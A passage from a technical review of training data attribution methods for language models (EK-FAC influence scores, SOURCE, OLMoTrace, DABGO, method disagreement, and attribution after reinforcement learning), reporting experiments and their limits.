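Bao and colleagues made two-stage scores practical for models with up to 3 billion parameters. The main obstacle is the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of parameters. They approximated it with EK-FAC, which works on each weight matrix separately.

For one matrix, let a be the layer's input and s the gradient with respect to its output. The gradient for the matrix is then the product s aᵀ. EK-FAC starts by treating a and s as independent, so that it can summarise the curvature with two small matrices, the average of aaᵀ and the average of ssᵀ. Their eigenvectors, Q_A and Q_S, give a set of directions. Because a and s are not really independent, EK-FAC then measures the average squared gradient along each direction and stores these values in a table Λ. To multiply a gradient V by the inverse Hessian, it calculates

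Q_S [(Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) / (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ

EK-FAC rotates the gradient into the chosen directions, divides each entry by the curvature in that direction, and rotates the result back. The small number λ, called damping, prevents division by values close to zero. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the full curvature has a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores 3 million numbers.

On a small transformer trained in one stage, EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from a slower method. After about 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds per query, compared with 914 seconds for the slower method. The correlation shows that EK-FAC evaluates the formula reasonably well, but not that the formula predicts retraining, because both methods use the same formula.

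Bao and colleagues also drop the factor α/N, since it is the same for every document and doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, however, the company can't use the scores to judge whether any of the documents mattered. In the one-parameter example, when α falls from 1 to 0.01, the score for the 6 without this factor goes from −1.5 to −2.97, nearly doubling in size, while the true effect becomes 50 times smaller.

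Even with EK-FAC, scoring a whole corpus would require a gradient for every document. Bao and colleagues therefore use a separate model to find the documents closest in meaning to the query, and score only those. For "A lacklustre sequel", that would probably select film reviews. A report on "lacklustre quarterly results" might never be scored, even if the base model learned the word from that report and others like it.

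The method was tested on BLOOMZ-560m, a version of BLOOM-560m fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given a question about a fact, it had to find the Wikipedia sentences that stated the fact. The candidates were the correct sentences, 100 chosen by word overlap, 100 that shared the answer, and 100 random ones. The two-stage method beat the one-stage method, word overlap and the other alternatives when the damping was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻⁴ it had little advantage over the one-stage method, because heavy damping outweighs the curvature and leaves both methods comparing gradients directly.

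In this implementation, α is part of the damping on the fine-tuning side, so α can't exceed that damping. The best results therefore came from settings that assume almost no connection between pre-training and fine-tuning, except in very flat directions. These results support using the method to search for facts more than they support its account of fine-tuning.

The model also may not have learned a fact from a sentence that states it. In many cases, it may not have learned the fact at all. BLOOMZ had the correct answer among its three most likely tokens for only 46% of the questions. BLOOM did for 5%, although the two models did about equally well at completing the original Wikipedia sentences (26% and 25%). Fine-tuning seems to have trained the model to answer questions using facts it had already learned.

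Bao and colleagues also examined two answers from dolly-v2-3b, an open assistant. Asked where fortune cookies originated, it wrongly said China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article contradicts this answer. It says that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and describes a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article may have strengthened an association between fortune cookies and China anyway, or it may have resembled the question more than the other candidates did. In the other case, the researchers prompted the model to write a toxic comment about Asians, and the highest-scoring document was a joke definition that mixed stereotypes with remarks about Chinese food. They did not retrain the model without these documents, so neither case shows that the document caused the answer.

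### Following the whole training run

Unrolling avoids the artificial penalty by following the effect of an example through the training steps. Suppose z appears in a batch of B examples at step k. Leaving it out shifts the weights by (η/B) ∇ℓ(z, θ_k), where η is the learning rate. Each later step changes that shift slightly, so that after T steps it is

Δθ_T ≈ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{k+1}) (η/B) ∇ℓ(z, θ_k)

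If z appears several times, the total is the sum of such terms. For a pre-training document, the later steps include the rest of pre-training and all of fine-tuning. The calculation doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

In the one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.1, each fine-tuning step keeps 90% of the shift. After 7 steps, 48% is left, close to the 50% that remains when α = 1. After 44 steps, 1% is left, as when α = 0.01. The penalty is a rough substitute for the length of fine-tuning.

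Exact unrolling requires the weights from every training step, which is impractical for a large model. Bae and colleagues developed an approximation called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments. A segment can correspond to a training stage. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) summarises the method as assuming that gradients and curvature are stationary and independent within each segment. Bae and colleagues used six saved versions of each model in their experiments.

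Bae and colleagues also used a more demanding test than removing single examples. They drew 100 random subsets of the training data, trained networks on each subset with several random seeds, and checked whether the examples' combined scores predicted the ranking of the networks' outputs. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for networks trained in several stages or stopped early. Bao and colleagues could not compare their method with SOURCE because no code was available.

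A single score for the whole training run can still hide changes in an example's effect. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. The example "dog" at first helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when the network had to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made sparrows harder to learn about. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. Removing examples for only a short period did the most damage when their estimated influence was highest.

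Lee and colleagues found similar changes in the Pythia language models. To measure the influence between two tokens, they sampled many slightly altered versions of a model's weights and checked whether the losses on the two tokens rose and fell together. Influence between tokens in repeated sequences started growing around training step 128, when the circuit that continues such sequences began to form, and peaked around step 30,000.

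Lee and colleagues note that methods like SOURCE add up contributions over time, so opposite effects may cancel out. If the company wants to know whether removing a document would change the final prediction, it can still rely on a total near zero, but that total doesn't show whether the document played any part in how the model learned. Their experiments covered only training from scratch, so they didn't test how influence changes when fine-tuning begins.

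### Similar text and influential text

Searching the training data for text that matches the model's output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It covers 4.6 trillion tokens across all training stages, only 1.6 billion of which come from post-training.

OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the prompt and answer. The search is fast because its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

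In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition math problem, and the tool found one of its calculations verbatim in the post-training data. The match is a useful lead, but Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting retrieved documents as having caused the output. The calculation gives the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which the model may well have been able to work out without that example.

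Exact matching also misses sources that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing tool on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share.

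Text matching is of little use for the film classifier, because the output is a label. The company could search for "lacklustre", but a web-scale corpus would contain the word many times. Removing any one of those documents would probably change nothing, even if together they taught the model the word. Influence scores for single documents can miss this combined effect too, so a causal test often has to remove a group of documents.

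*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates *contributive* attribution, which traces how training data shaped behaviour, from *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support an output. It cites research on fact tracing in which some of the most influential examples never stated the fact but reinforced general associations, such as what kind of answer a question usually has. The fortune cookie article may be one such example.

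Even a good contributive score may not identify the right data to remove. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on a small language model that produced toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common words and isolated terms in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised clusters of influential tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

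Text matching can still find influential examples when an output repeats facts. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literature. Their method, DABGO, trains copies of the model towards and away from a generated text, then finds the training examples whose loss differs most between the copies. They compared it with BM25, a standard search method based on shared words. To measure influence with little compute, they trained the original model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and recorded the percentage change in the generated text's probability.

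| Examples chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literature, top 1 | Literature, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

BM25 did about as well as DABGO for facts, but much worse on the top 20 for literature, where the generated text imitates a style more than it repeats particular statements. This measure favours text that resembles the output, because one more training step on similar text will change the output's probability whether or not the original training depended on that text.

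Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained the literature model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples. Removing DABGO's top-ranked examples raised the loss on the generated text more than removing those of BM25 or two other methods. This is direct causal evidence, but it covers only four generated sentences and a model with a single training stage.

### Disagreement between methods

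*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports that different methods mostly don't agree on which examples matter. Agreement would have given some reassurance where retraining is too expensive. The study compared 12 methods on 35 language models fine-tuned with LoRA, scoring 1,000 training documents for each model. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's text embeddings, or shared words.

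Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65% only if one method used embeddings and the other used shared words.

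Testing how well one method predicts another's results can overstate how much the two agree. Methods that compare gradients directly predicted the results of a method that adjusts them for curvature quite well, although the average correlation between their rankings was close to zero. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so a method that ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order would count as a perfect predictor. The rankings probably agreed for some queries and were reversed for others, which would be a serious problem for anyone substituting one method for the other.

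When a method that needs little compute selects candidates for one that needs more, Schoenegger and Roth recommend using two methods of the same kind. Bao and colleagues select candidates with embeddings and score them with gradients, so their filter may discard the documents that would have scored highest. But the comparison behind the recommendation covered fine-tuning data, and pre-training data might give different results. It also included no retraining, so it can't show which methods are right.

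Their manual inspection gives some idea of why the methods differ. BM25 often selected examples that shared a prompt template with the query. Gradients and embeddings more often selected examples that called for similar behaviour, sometimes grouping refusals of harmful requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. For models that learn a way of responding from fine-tuning data, shared words may be a poor guide to which examples influenced an output.

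### Attribution after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes tracing harder still. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal first used ten examples to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the model's attempts were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods could identify the attempts that had received the bonus.

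The methods mostly found the training steps in which the model learned anything. Between 38% and 42% of the attempts they selected were correct, compared with about 9% by chance, but ranking steps by the size of their gradient, with no information about the behaviour, gave 39% to 42%. Gradient size was informative because the bonus made rewards differ between attempts at the same prompt, and in this kind of reinforcement learning only such differences produce a gradient. Within those steps, none of the methods did clearly better than chance, because all the attempts in a step shared a single recorded gradient.

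Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each attempt in a new set. An attempt's fluency, as scored by the model, predicted whether it contained "QZXBT" at least as well as any gradient method did. After correction for fluency, the main method had AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three training runs. When Nautiyal generated new attempts from the second model, the method's AUC for that model fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

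Yet the bonus did have a causal effect. In a similar earlier experiment, retraining without the attempts that had received the bonus lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect. The one consistent signal Nautiyal found was that the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for the behaviour in all three runs, so scoring individual tokens may work better than scoring whole attempts.

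Tracing a pre-training document through this stage would be harder than tracing a rewarded attempt. Because the model learns from its own answers, removing the document could change the answers it writes, which of them earn a reward, and therefore what it learns next. The two-stage formulas leave out this effect because they treat the fine-tuning data as fixed.
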